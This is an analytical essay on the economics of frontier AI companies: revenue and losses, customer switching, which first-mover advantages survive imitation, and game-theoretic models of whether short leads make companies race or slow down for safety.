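Anthropic's net loss in the third quarter was $23.3 billion, much larger than its operating loss of $0.57 billion. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, blamed the net loss mainly on computing costs, but the operating loss already includes those costs. If both figures are right, nearly all of the net loss came from items outside the running of the business, so it is weak evidence of whether selling AI is profitable.

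The filing to the American stock market regulator that Rubio-Licht reported on describes a more serious risk. Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion of that due before the end of 2030. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and much of it comes without long-term contracts, so the company is relying on revenue it could lose at short notice to meet very long commitments.

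Investors have become somewhat warier. Anthropic set a price range for its IPO in November that valued it at $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion, after bankers talked of more than $2 trillion that summer. OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion for lack of interest and accepted a lower valuation. CzechCrunch also reported a wider sell-off in technology shares, so doubts about the two companies cannot explain all of these changes.

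The accounts show that a company can take in very large sums without a long technical lead. Anthropic took in its $17 billion while OpenAI and Google were close behind and open-weight models trailed by about half a year. It is much less clear whether a company can make a lasting profit this way.

### Do customers leave?

Customers of AI companies seem to switch models readily but switch suppliers much less often. In *Demand for LLMs*, an early study of OpenRouter, Fradkin (2025) found that new models gain users quickly and that usage of them levels off within weeks. Some releases mainly took customers from rival models, while others mainly brought in new customers. Many apps on OpenRouter used several models at once.

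Demirer and colleagues extended this work with data on businesses that use Microsoft's Azure cloud service. On OpenRouter, a model usually stayed the most popular for only a few months. The ten models that led in December 2025 had a fifth of the market four months earlier, and none existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point during the year.

The study also found a good deal of inertia. When Anthropic released a new model in its mid-sized Sonnet family, most of the new model's customers came from older Sonnet models rather than from competitors. More than half of firms used only one model in any given month. Most of the others still gave one model more than 90 percent of their work, which Demirer and colleagues took as a sign that these firms were experimenting.

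Lower prices alone do not make most customers switch either. Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet they never reached 30 percent of tokens used on OpenRouter, and their share had been falling since August 2025. Even when several companies hosted the same model, one that cut its price by 10 percent gained only slightly more than 10 percent in usage, so the cut hardly changed its revenue, at least in the short run. The study calls these estimates preliminary.

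OpenRouter is a vendor that earns a fee on each purchase. Its usage data should exaggerate how often customers in general switch models, because it attracts developers who want to switch easily. That makes the loyalty in its data more convincing. Neither the OpenRouter data nor the Azure data include subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Survey figures from large companies, collected in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), show that only 11 percent of business teams changed their AI supplier in a year, while 66 percent moved to a newer model from a supplier they already used. Yet OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent.

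Market growth explains how both can be true. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that business spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. In a market growing that fast, a supplier can lose half its share without losing many customers, because most of the new spending goes elsewhere. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* observes that companies rarely replace one AI developer with another and more often add a second.

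One reason for this might be that customers stay with the first model that solves their problem. A company that has built and tested a product around one model would have to repeat that work to switch, and it may not need what the new model adds. This would give an advantage to the first company to make a particular job possible, even after others can do it too. Demirer and colleagues found that translation and role-playing apps mostly used models well below the frontier, while programmers used models close to it. The evidence fits this explanation only loosely. A firm might also use one model because it is the cheapest adequate one, or because its cloud provider offers it.

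Programmers have the most reason to want the newest model, and at least one large group of them has switched suppliers. In May 2026, Anthropic's models did 57 percent of the coding work of several hundred engineers at Rippling, an HR software company, and OpenAI's did 16 percent. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reports that the positions had reversed by October and attributes the change to OpenAI's efforts to undercut Anthropic on price. This is one customer, but it shows that a large account can move within months.

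### Which advantages survive imitation

In AI, technological leadership is the weakest of the first-mover advantages that Montgomery and Lieberman described. A leader can charge extra for a capability for a few months, but then it needs a better model or a lower price.

Switching costs last longer, but they depend less on the model than on the tools built around it. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* notes that changing models is almost effortless on platforms like OpenRouter. It is harder when the model is part of a tool that employees use all day. CzechCrunch attributes Anthropic's overtaking of OpenAI to Claude Code, which automates much of a programmer's work. The engineers at Rippling suggest that even this advantage can disappear when a rival offers a similar tool for less.

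ChatGPT made OpenAI the first AI company to reach a mass market, and it still has about 100 million paying users. OpenAI has also sold advertising in ChatGPT since February 2026, and said in August that this business was on course for $1 billion a year. But its early start did not protect its share of business customers, and the popularity of its brand with the public has not made it profitable.

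The advantage from user data is mostly an expectation so far. Morningstar, an investment research company, argues that more usage helps a company improve its models and tools, which attracts more usage, but it admits that these advantages are not yet fully formed. OpenAI had the most customers early on, yet Anthropic passed it in revenue and several companies share the lead in capability, which suggests that customer data does not give a decisive edge. A company also needs only enough users to learn from, and all the leading developers have many millions of conversations to study.

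Access to computing power looks like a more durable advantage. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. When capacity is scarce, a company that reserved chips and electricity early can serve customers whom its rivals have to turn away. Large buyers also get discounts, and Morningstar expects the leading developers to save further by designing their own chips. A follower can copy a model in six months but cannot build a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips that fast.

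Even so, computing power goes to whoever can pay for it, whether or not they were first, and Google and Meta could outspend most early leaders. Large commitments also become a burden if prices fall faster than usage grows, because Anthropic would still owe its suppliers while its customers could leave. A shortage helps followers, since customers who can't get enough capacity from the leader will buy it elsewhere.

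The commercial advantages that best survive imitation are therefore established customer relationships, a product built around the model, and plenty of computing power. A company can gain all three without being first to a capability. Anthropic started behind OpenAI and gained them by staying close to the frontier and selling a tool that programmers wanted. A company that fell well behind would probably lose them, because the customers who spend most on new models, such as programmers, would have a reason to leave. For most companies, the reward for speed is staying among the leaders, which requires keeping up with each new model.

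## Why might fast imitation weaken the incentive to race?

Taking risks to reach the front may not be worth it if a company stays there for only a few months. Several writers have argued that because leads are short, racing in AI is a mistake or there is no race to win. Economists have also built models in which companies slow down because they cannot get ahead of each other, or because they would rather let a rival go first. These arguments are strong as long as the rival would not have reached the front anyway.

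### A small prize that soon disappears

Suppose a company could release a powerful new model today or spend two more months testing it. If it releases today, it can charge a premium until its rivals catch up. Other leading companies often catch up within weeks, and open-weight developers within about half a year. Some rivals will also undercut it. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) describes how a smaller firm can distill a larger firm's model and sell a similar one for less because it saves the cost of gathering data. Coming second is then worth nearly as much as coming first. In the RAND game, this made waiting the better choice, provided the rival waited too.

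A company also seems to lose little by waiting. Few business customers change suppliers in any one year, so a company that releases a model two months after a rival will probably keep most of its customers. Like latecomers in other industries, it can learn from the pioneer's experience, which in AI includes seeing which failures do harm.

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations thought that "first-mover advantages for this generation of AI models may be limited", because DeepSeek had built on open models and on the outputs of closed ones. His comments were collected by Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*. He did not predict that competition would ease, and he found it unsurprising that companies and countries compete so hard over a technology with so many economic uses.

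In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) expect only minimal rewards for being temporarily ahead in AI. They point out that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing in the space race. Ideas leak out through papers, products and employees who change jobs, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its competitors too. For example, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small company, used it to take the lead. AI products also have few network effects, meaning that a customer gains little from using the same model as everyone else.

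They acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down, whereas they think AI advances spread more easily. But AI companies also need computing power, which followers cannot copy quickly, so the contrast is weaker than it looks.

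Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the assumption that a burst of speed can produce a lasting lead. According to Stanford's AI Index, the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.26 percent in January 2024 to 1.70 percent in February 2025. The gap shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much computing capacity and attracted nearly 12 times as much private investment. Abiri concludes that governments that drop safety rules to get ahead accept permanent risks in return for temporary benefits. The end date makes the argument look stronger, since the gap was unusually small in February 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, and Epoch AI's later measurements do not show it continuing to close. But those measurements support Abiri's broader claim that leads last for months rather than years.

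Both works mainly urge governments to stop treating safety rules as a handicap. Neither claims that short leads would stop companies from competing. Arbel and Tokson expect "normal competitive pressures" to continue without a national race, though they think companies would then balance speed and safety more carefully.

### When nobody can get ahead

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how fast companies would develop AI if speed gave them no advantage over each other. In the model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it outperforms human experts in every field. During this period, the companies might lose control of their AI, with catastrophic results. Going more slowly gives them more time to learn how to prevent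 that.

Company *n* chooses the amount of research that gives it the highest value of:

*Uₙ* = exp(−*H*) × exp(−*rTₙ*) × (*Πpₙ* + *B*)

*H* is the cumulative hazard, the total danger from the three companies over the whole period, and exp(−*H*) is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. *Tₙ* is when the company finishes, and *r* is the rate at which it discounts later payoffs, 0.25 percent a month. *B* is what the company is worth at the end if there is no catastrophe. *Π* is an extra prize for commercial leadership, which the company wins with probability *pₙ*.

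Finishing early raises a company's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. A company level with two rivals has a 33 percent chance. A one-year head start raises that to 55 percent, and by the same formula a four-month head start gives about 40 percent.

Companies go too fast in this model because each ignores part of the harm its speed does to the others. A catastrophe caused by one company would destroy the value of all three, but that company considers only the added danger to itself. Speed also raises a company's chance of winning the prize by lowering its rivals' chances, which doesn't benefit the industry as a whole.

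Suppose one of three equally matched companies considers delaying by a month. It would lose 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the money would come later, and another 2.5 percent because its chance of winning the prize would fall. But it counts only a third of the safety benefit, since the other two companies receive the rest. The delay is worthwhile for the company only if the whole benefit is at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. If a common rule delayed all three companies by a month, their chances of winning would not change, and a benefit of 0.25 percent would be enough.

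| Situation | Cost of a month's delay to one company | Safety benefit needed to justify it | Computing spent on research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race for the prize | 2.75% | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| The same, but a head start counts for half as much | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8% | 49% |
| The same, but a head start counts for nothing | 0.25% | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

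The second row is closest to the argument that fast imitation weakens the incentive to race, because a head start is worth less when customers can soon get an equally good model elsewhere. Halving the value of a head start cuts research from 50 percent of each company's computing to 8 percent.

The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. Gan took the starting risk of 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing companies spend half their computing on research, and set the value of a head start at whatever number would make them do so. The contest for the prize explains 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if one removes it first, but only 39 percent if one first makes each company count all the danger it creates. With a starting risk of 25 percent, those shares fall to 69 and 20 percent.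 Shorter leads would weaken only the contest, so they might leave much of the danger in place.

Gan finds that if all three companies publish their capabilities findings immediately, the contest disappears, because they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Each company's research then moves all three forward, but only by a third as much as it would have moved that company alone. The company therefore gains only a third as much from speeding up, which matches the third of the danger that it counts, so it acts as if it also counted the danger to the others. As a result, the companies slow to the pace they would choose together, with no rule to force them.

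Real imitation falls well short of this, because fast followers in AI still take weeks or months to catch up. Gan points out that a company that delays publishing has a head start until it publishes, which brings back part of the contest. Keeping research private gives a company a reason to hurry again. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read published findings.

Cheap imitation could also make racing worse by bringing more companies to the frontier. In Gan's main version, the safety benefit that would persuade a company to wait rises from 5.0 percent with two companies to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four, because each has more rivals to take the prize from. If imitation halved the value of a head start but also added a fourth company, the figure would be 5.8 percent. That is below the 8.3 percent for three companies, so in this example imitation still weakens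 the incentive to race overall. This result assumes that extra companies do not add to the industry's total danger when all move at the same pace. If each company instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, more companies need not mean a faster race, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

The model also leaves out the money that companies earn during the period. It counts only what each company is worth at the end, so companies in the model can cut research almost to zero without losing customers. Real companies that did this would lose the premium that a new AI model earns each month, which may be a large part of why they hurry.

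### Letting a rival go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines whether companies would delay a release to learn from a rival. In its setup, two companies each have a new AI model that is unsafe with probability *λ*, and each can release its model in either of two periods. A safe model earns a company 1 per period if the company has the market to itself. An unsafe model costs the company *L* in liability, and the company then withdraws it. If both companies are in the market, they share these gains and losses.

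A company that waits can test its model privately during the first period. The test never fails a safe model, but it may miss an unsafe one. If its rival releases first, the company can also learn from what happens, and it learns more if the two models have similar risks. But a rival that releases a safe model first keeps more than half of the market in the second period.

The model is most interesting when releasing an untested product loses money on average, because otherwise both companies release immediately and have nothing to decide. A release can lose money on average even if the product is more likely to be safe than dangerous. If a failure costs nine times as much as a success earns, a risk of just over 10 percent is enough.

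If tests are perfect, a company learns nothing extra from its rival, and the only reason to release early is to gain market share. The expected loss from releasing early is *λL* − (1 − *λ*). The expected gain is

*δ* × (probability that both models are safe) × (*k* − ½)

where *k* is the early company's later share of the market and *δ* is the weight on the second period. If the gain exceeds the loss, both companies release early, although both would earn more if they waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If the gain is between half the loss and the whole loss, each company rushes only if it expects the other to, because two companies that release together split the loss. If the gain is smaller still, both wait.

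The table below applies these conditions to invented numbers. Each model has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, a failure loses as much as a success earns, and both periods count equally. The expected loss from an early release is then 0.10.

| Early company's later market share | The two models' risks are unrelated | Risks are partly shared (correlation 0.5) | Risks are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
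| 60% | Both wait | Both wait | Both wait |
| 70% | Both wait | Both wait or both rush | Both wait or both rush |
| 90% | Both wait or both rush | Both rush | Both rush |

Fast imitation should reduce the advantage of releasing early, which makes waiting more likely. But it may also make the companies' models more alike, which makes rushing more likely. If the models' safety risks are unrelated, a company's rival may well turn out to have an unsafe model and leave the market. If the risks are identical and one model is safe, the other is too, so the companies will certainly compete for customers later and an early share of the market is worth more.

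The result changes when tests are unreliable. Each company then learns more from a rival's release than from its own tests, so it would rather the rival went first. Sometimes neither releases, even though both would earn more if they did. When the first-mover advantage is weak, this delay becomes the main problem, and greater similarity generally makes it worse. Similarity therefore tends to worsen rushing when early release brings a large advantage, and waiting when it does not.

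The delay hurts the companies' profits but may not hurt anyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when an accident would do enough harm and the two periods matter about equally, society does best if neither company releases early.

Distillation is likely to make the student model similar to its teacher. Choi and colleagues note that AI systems adapted from the same few models may inherit the same flaws, and a student model may similarly pick up its teacher's flaws. If so, a company that distills a rival's model has a good reason to let the rival go first and see what goes wrong. It may still learn less than it hopes, because its copy could lack the safeguards that prevented problems in the original.

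The danger of a race to the bottom applies less to distillation. In the model, both companies could release in the first period, but a company that distills a rival's newest model must wait for the rival to release it. The warning about similar technologies applies better to companies that build similar models separately and could each release first.

Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which would weaken the first-mover advantage by making alternatives cheaper. Gan also finds that openness slows companies down, though in Gan's account this is because nobody can get ahead of a shared frontier. Open weights might have a drawback in Choi and colleagues' model, since companies building on the same weights would have more similar risks. Choi and colleagues also recommend giving academic researchers more access to data and computing power, partly to encourage different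 approaches.

### Would the rival have arrived anyway?

The cost of waiting depends on whether the rival advances by copying the leader or by its own independent work. Suppose being ahead earns a company an extra $100 million a month, its lead would last four months, and it is considering a two-month delay for more safety testing.

| Type of rival | Rival catches up if the company releases now | Rival catches up if the company waits two months | Earnings from the delayed lead |
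|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent follower | Month 4 | Month 6 | $400 million |
| Partly dependent follower | Month 4 | Month 5 | $300 million |
| Independent rival | Month 4 | Month 4 | $200 million |

A dependent follower needs four months after release to study and copy the new model. If the company delays release by two months, it still earns $400 million, but two months later, which costs it about $2 million at Gan's discount rate. An independent rival will be ready in month 4 regardless, so the same delay halves the lead and costs $200 million. If a follower slows by one month for every two that the leader waits, the cost is between these amounts.

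Even when the follower depends on the leader, a delay does the leader little harm only if it happens once. A company that spent two extra months on every model would release fewer models over the years and have fewer periods in the lead.

The example also shows a limit to the claim that a short lead is a small prize. Against an independent rival, each month of delay costs the company $100 million, whether its lead would have lasted four months or twelve. A shorter lead reduces the total the company can lose before the rival draws level, but not the cost of the next month of delay.

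In Gan's model, the racing companies are independent rivals, and one company slowing down achieves little. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 percent of its computing, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three slow down. If companies publish immediately, however, each depends on the shared frontier, and Gan finds that they slow down without being forced to.

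The argument that fast imitation weakens the incentive to race therefore holds only if followers would slow down when the leader did. Open-weight developers partly fit that description. Arbel and Tokson give the example of OpenAI's o1. Researchers had long suspected that models would be more capable if they could work for longer on a problem, but o1's release showed that the idea worked at scale. Competitors then shifted their efforts to it, and R1 followed within months. If OpenAI had waited two months longer, R1 might well have come later too.

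R1 probably would not have come a full two months later, though, since DeepSeek had developed most of its ingredients during 2024. Arbel and Tokson also think that o1 shifted the competition from computing power towards algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate. Meta reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's methods after R1, so followers can become leaders on particular techniques. The delay to Z.ai's flagship model in late 2026 suggests some dependence on the leaders, though chip limits may explain part of the delay.

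These examples don't measure how much a follower would slow down for each month the leader waits. But since distillation helps followers most in new fields, a company that has just found something new, as OpenAI had with o1, probably loses less by waiting than one that is improving a well-known method.

Judging by their release dates, the leading companies depend on each other much less than followers depend on them. A lead ends when the first rival catches up, so the closest independent rival determines how much of the lead a delay loses. If that rival is a month behind and a dependent follower is four months behind, a one-month delay loses the whole lead, however long the follower would have waited. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually face this problem because they are each other's closest competitors.

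## Why might small gaps make racing constant instead?

Short leads reduce what a company can gain from one release, but against an independent rival they do not reduce what it loses with each month of delay. They also leave the company less time for safety work. A company that is one month ahead falls a month behind if it spends two months on testing, and then has to win back the lead while its rival collects the premium. If leads never last longer than a month, it faces the same problem with every model it builds.

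Economists developed much of the theory behind continual racing decades ago to explain how firms compete for patents, and several recent papers add the risk of a catastrophe. Almost all of this work leaves out imitation, so it applies most directly to rivals that advance by their own efforts.

### How a secure lead ends a race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) studied when a patent race stays competitive and when it collapses into a monopoly. They found that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can drive out its rivals.

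Suppose two firms each need to complete 100 units of research to win a patent, and one of them has already completed the first unit. The leader can match any pace the follower sets and finish first. The follower can see this, so it drops out rather than spend money on a race it is sure to lose, just as it would if it were 50 units behind. The leader can then work at whatever pace suits it.

The result depends on whether the follower can leapfrog, meaning overtake the leader and become the favourite to win. If research has several stages and luck plays a part in each, an early breakthrough can put the follower in front. If the leader learns of the follower's progress only after a delay, the follower can also speed up and pass before the leader responds. When leapfrogging is possible, both firms have a reason to keep spending.

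AI development looks much more like the race with leapfrogging, because Google and OpenAI have repeatedly taken the lead from each other and neither has given up after losing it.

Later models let firms vary how hard they work. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap between them narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), Grossman and Shapiro studied a two-stage race and found that the leader does more research than the follower, and that both do more if the follower catches up.

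In races like these, intense rivalry tends to fade on its own. The follower works less hard than the leader, so it usually falls further behind, and both firms ease off as the gap widens.

Imitation could prevent that, because a follower that learns from the leader's products and published methods can close the gap without matching the leader's effort. This returns both firms to the position in which they work hardest. The argument goes beyond the models, in which a follower advances only through its own research. Firms in the models also compete for a single prize, a patent that legally shuts out the loser. An AI company that comes second can start selling its model the following week, so it has less to fear from losing.

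### Escaping a level rival

In models of step-by-step innovation, firms improve their products repeatedly instead of competing for a single prize, and a firm that is behind must catch up before it can take the lead. Aghion and colleagues brought this idea into the theory of economic growth in 2001. The best-known conclusion from these models is that evenly matched firms have the strongest reason to innovate.

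A firm's incentive to innovate depends on how much an improvement adds to the profit it already makes. Suppose two level firms compete so hard on price that each earns $10 million a quarter. If one gets a step ahead, it earns $40 million and the other earns $5 million. A level firm therefore gains $30 million a quarter by innovating, while a firm that is behind gains only $5 million by catching up. A firm that is already ahead may gain very little from another step, because it has most of the customers. Fiercer price competition strengthens the effect. If it cut the profits of level firms to $2 million, getting one step ahead would add $38 million a quarter.

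Imitation brings firms back level, where they have the most to gain from the next innovation, but it also shortens the time they enjoy that gain. With the first set of numbers, a lead that lasts a year is worth $120 million. If leads last only three months, each is worth $30 million, and companies have to compete four times a year for the same $120 million. Whether that produces more research depends on the cost of a new model. Racing for each lead may be worthwhile if a model costs $20 million, but if it costs $50 million, no one would build one for a three-month lead alone.

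In the step-by-step model in Steinmetz (2008), *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation*, whether firms relax once they are well ahead depends on whether they gain lasting experience from research. If they gain none, the leader works harder as its lead grows, because it wants to avoid having to compete later, but if they do gain experience, leaders ease off. AI companies probably learn a good deal from each model they train, which would put them closer to the second case. If so, a comfortable lead would allow a company to slow down, but fast followers keep leads too short for that.

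### The leader's margin for safety

These models describe how hard firms work but not the risks they take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a company's lead relates to its safety.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Going from complete safety to no precautions therefore raises a team's score as much as one extra unit of capability.

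Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the best team is ahead of the second by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by setting its own safety more than Δ lower. It would then succeed with a probability just under *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile when

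*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*)

and subtracting *s* from both sides and rearranging gives *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/*e*. If it goes any higher, the second team will take the extra risk and overtake it. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader's safety is Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

| Leader's gap | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
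|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Safety 0.2, disaster 80% | Safety 0.4, disaster 60% |
| 0.6 | Safety 0.6, disaster 40% | Safety 1, disaster 0% |

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the second team would have about a 0.2 chance of success if it overtook the leader. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to try. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the second team would try, because overtaking would be worth about 0.3 and accepting defeat only 0.25. With a gap of 0.6 and the same enmity, the formula gives 1.2, so the leader can take every precaution and still win.

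The second team doesn't overtake the leader in any of these cases, but the possibility that it might is enough to make the leader cut its precautions. The closer the second team is, the more the leader has to cut.

Armstrong and colleagues also drew the teams' capabilities at random from a fixed range. If the range runs from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, their formula gives a 67 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 percent with five, because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability when more teams compete. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance with two teams is 50 percent. They were surprised that information makes the race more dangerous. In AI, public benchmarks and frequent releases give every company a rough idea of how close its rivals are.

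Fast imitation reduces the gap, Δ, by bringing the second team closer. It may also reduce enmity, *e*, because a team that can soon build an equally good AI has less reason to mind coming second. If the gap is 0.6 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.6. Suppose imitation then cuts the gap to 0.2. If enmity stays at 1, safety falls to 0.2. If enmity falls to one third, safety stays at 0.6, and if enmity falls further, safety rises. Imitation therefore makes the leader more careful only if it reduces enmity proportionally more than it reduces the gap.

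Armstrong and colleagues did not include imitation in their model, and their race ends when someone builds the first AI. A developer that needs to copy the leader's finished model could not build the first one, so it would not count as the second team in their formula. The relevant gap is the small one among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That gap matters less if a company cannot gain much speed by skimping on safety, and Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger falls as capability becomes more important relative to risk-taking.

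### More companies at the front

Imitation also lets more companies reach the frontier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide a limited budget between safety and speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe rises. In Gan's model, extra companies also make waiting harder to justify, though the companies there compete for a commercial prize.

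Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of companies above which the expected value of building AGI turns from positive to negative, yet companies still race. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

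As an invented example, suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every company 100. Otherwise, it is worth 100 to the company that builds it and nothing to the others. Building it is worth 40 − 60 = −20, while letting a rival build it is worth −60. Every company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so.

This reasoning depends on a large reward for being first, which UChicago Harris lists as one of the model's two starting assumptions. Fast imitation would shrink that reward. If the companies that come second could each collect 80 in the good case, letting a rival build AGI would be worth 32 − 60 = −28, only 8 worse than building it. A company would still prefer to be first, but a small cost, or a little extra danger from hurrying, could reverse that preference.

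When companies have more money and chips, AGI always arrives sooner on average, but the chance that it causes a catastrophe falls if there are fewer companies than the critical number and rises if there are more. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make a race between few companies safer because each can afford to spend more on safety as well as speed. The paper therefore gives a reason to worry about imitation regardless of how long leads are. By making it cheaper to join the leading companies, imitation could push their number past the point where extra resources help.

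In this model, if one company convincingly commits to moving more carefully, its rivals should slow down too, because they have less to keep pace with. But its rivals would be hard to convince if the company could resume racing at any time.

### Profits at every moment

Armstrong and colleagues, like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, model a race that someone eventually wins, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models one with no finish line. They wrote the paper in September 2026, soon after Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow AI development until safety research and institutions catch up. They wanted to know when profit-seeking companies would do this without being forced to by a government.

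In the model, two companies each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A company's capability is the total of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that society can handle safely. It rises at a fixed speed, *g*, which is slower than racing and which the companies cannot change. There is no danger while the leading company's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. A pause does not remove this danger until the threshold catches up.

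At each moment, a company with capability *A* and a rival with capability *A′* earns a profit of

exp(*αA* − *βA′*)

Each company's profit rises with its own progress at a rate *α* and falls with its rival's progress at a smaller rate *β*, so if both advance together, both earn more. Nobody ever wins, and a company that falls behind loses profit every day until it catches up, as real companies do when programmers switch to a better model.

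Companies can either race forever or pace. When two pacing companies are level, they advance together at speed *g*, keep to the safety threshold and run no risk. If one is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides when to wait for it.

In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant *λ* above the safety threshold. Profits grow at a rate *α* − *β* if both companies race and *g*(*α* − *β*) if both pace. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to their growth rate but exposes them to the hazard *λ*, so both are better off pacing if *λ* exceeds the added growth.

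A company that expects its rival to race whatever happens has to make a different calculation. The rival's progress will reduce its profit in either case, so slowing down costs it the full (1 − *g*)*α*. It will slow down by itself only if *λ* is larger than that. These two quantities divide the model into three regions:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and companies cannot sustain permanent pacing.
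- If the hazard is between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, either behaviour is stable, and what each company does depends on what it expects from the other.
- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent racing is no longer stable, but pacing is.

When danger increases with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh instead use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the increasing one.

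To get a sense of the sizes, suppose a year of racing would double a company's profit if its rival stood still, and a year of racing by the rival would cut it by a third. These numbers are invented, but they give the following boundaries for the annual chance of a disaster:

| Companies' behaviour | Safety advances at half racing speed | Safety advances at nine tenths of racing speed |
|---|---|---|
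| They race | Below 13% | Below 3% |
| They may race or pace | 13% to 29% | 3% to 7% |
| They can pace but not race forever | Above 29% | Above 7% |

In the first column, both companies would keep racing at a 10 percent annual risk of destroying their business. Faster safety progress makes pacing much easier to sustain, because companies give up less growth by staying within the threshold. Companies may be less reckless than the table suggests, since Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits among the losses from a disaster. They note that companies would find it easier to pace if they cared about the harm to everyone else.

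A small lead also offers little protection in the model because the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.2 and its rival is at 0.1. Safety advances at half of racing speed, and the hazard is in the middle region. The leader waits for its rival if it expects the rival to pace after catching up. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races too, because racing earns it 0.3448 for each unit of its starting profit and waiting earns 0.3396.

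The difference is only about 1.5 percent, but waiting would gain little safety, because the rival would close the gap after a fifth of a unit of time and end the safe period. The shorter the lead, the less safety a company can gain by slowing down alone. If the companies were already level, it would gain none, because its rival would immediately set the frontier.

Companies in the middle region can also reach pacing through threats. Each company paces as long as the other does, and races forever once either stops. This sustains pacing whenever both companies prefer it to racing together, provided the hazard never gets so high that the threat to race is not credible. It relies on each company seeing the other's progress, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when progress is hidden.

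Even where pacing is stable, it does not begin from every starting point. If the leader is already far past the safety threshold, waiting for the threshold to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and remaining exposed to danger in the meantime, so the leader races. Companies that have raced for years might find that it is too late to start pacing.

### Seeing a rival stop

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) used these remarks to introduce a simpler model in which companies want to stop if their rivals do.

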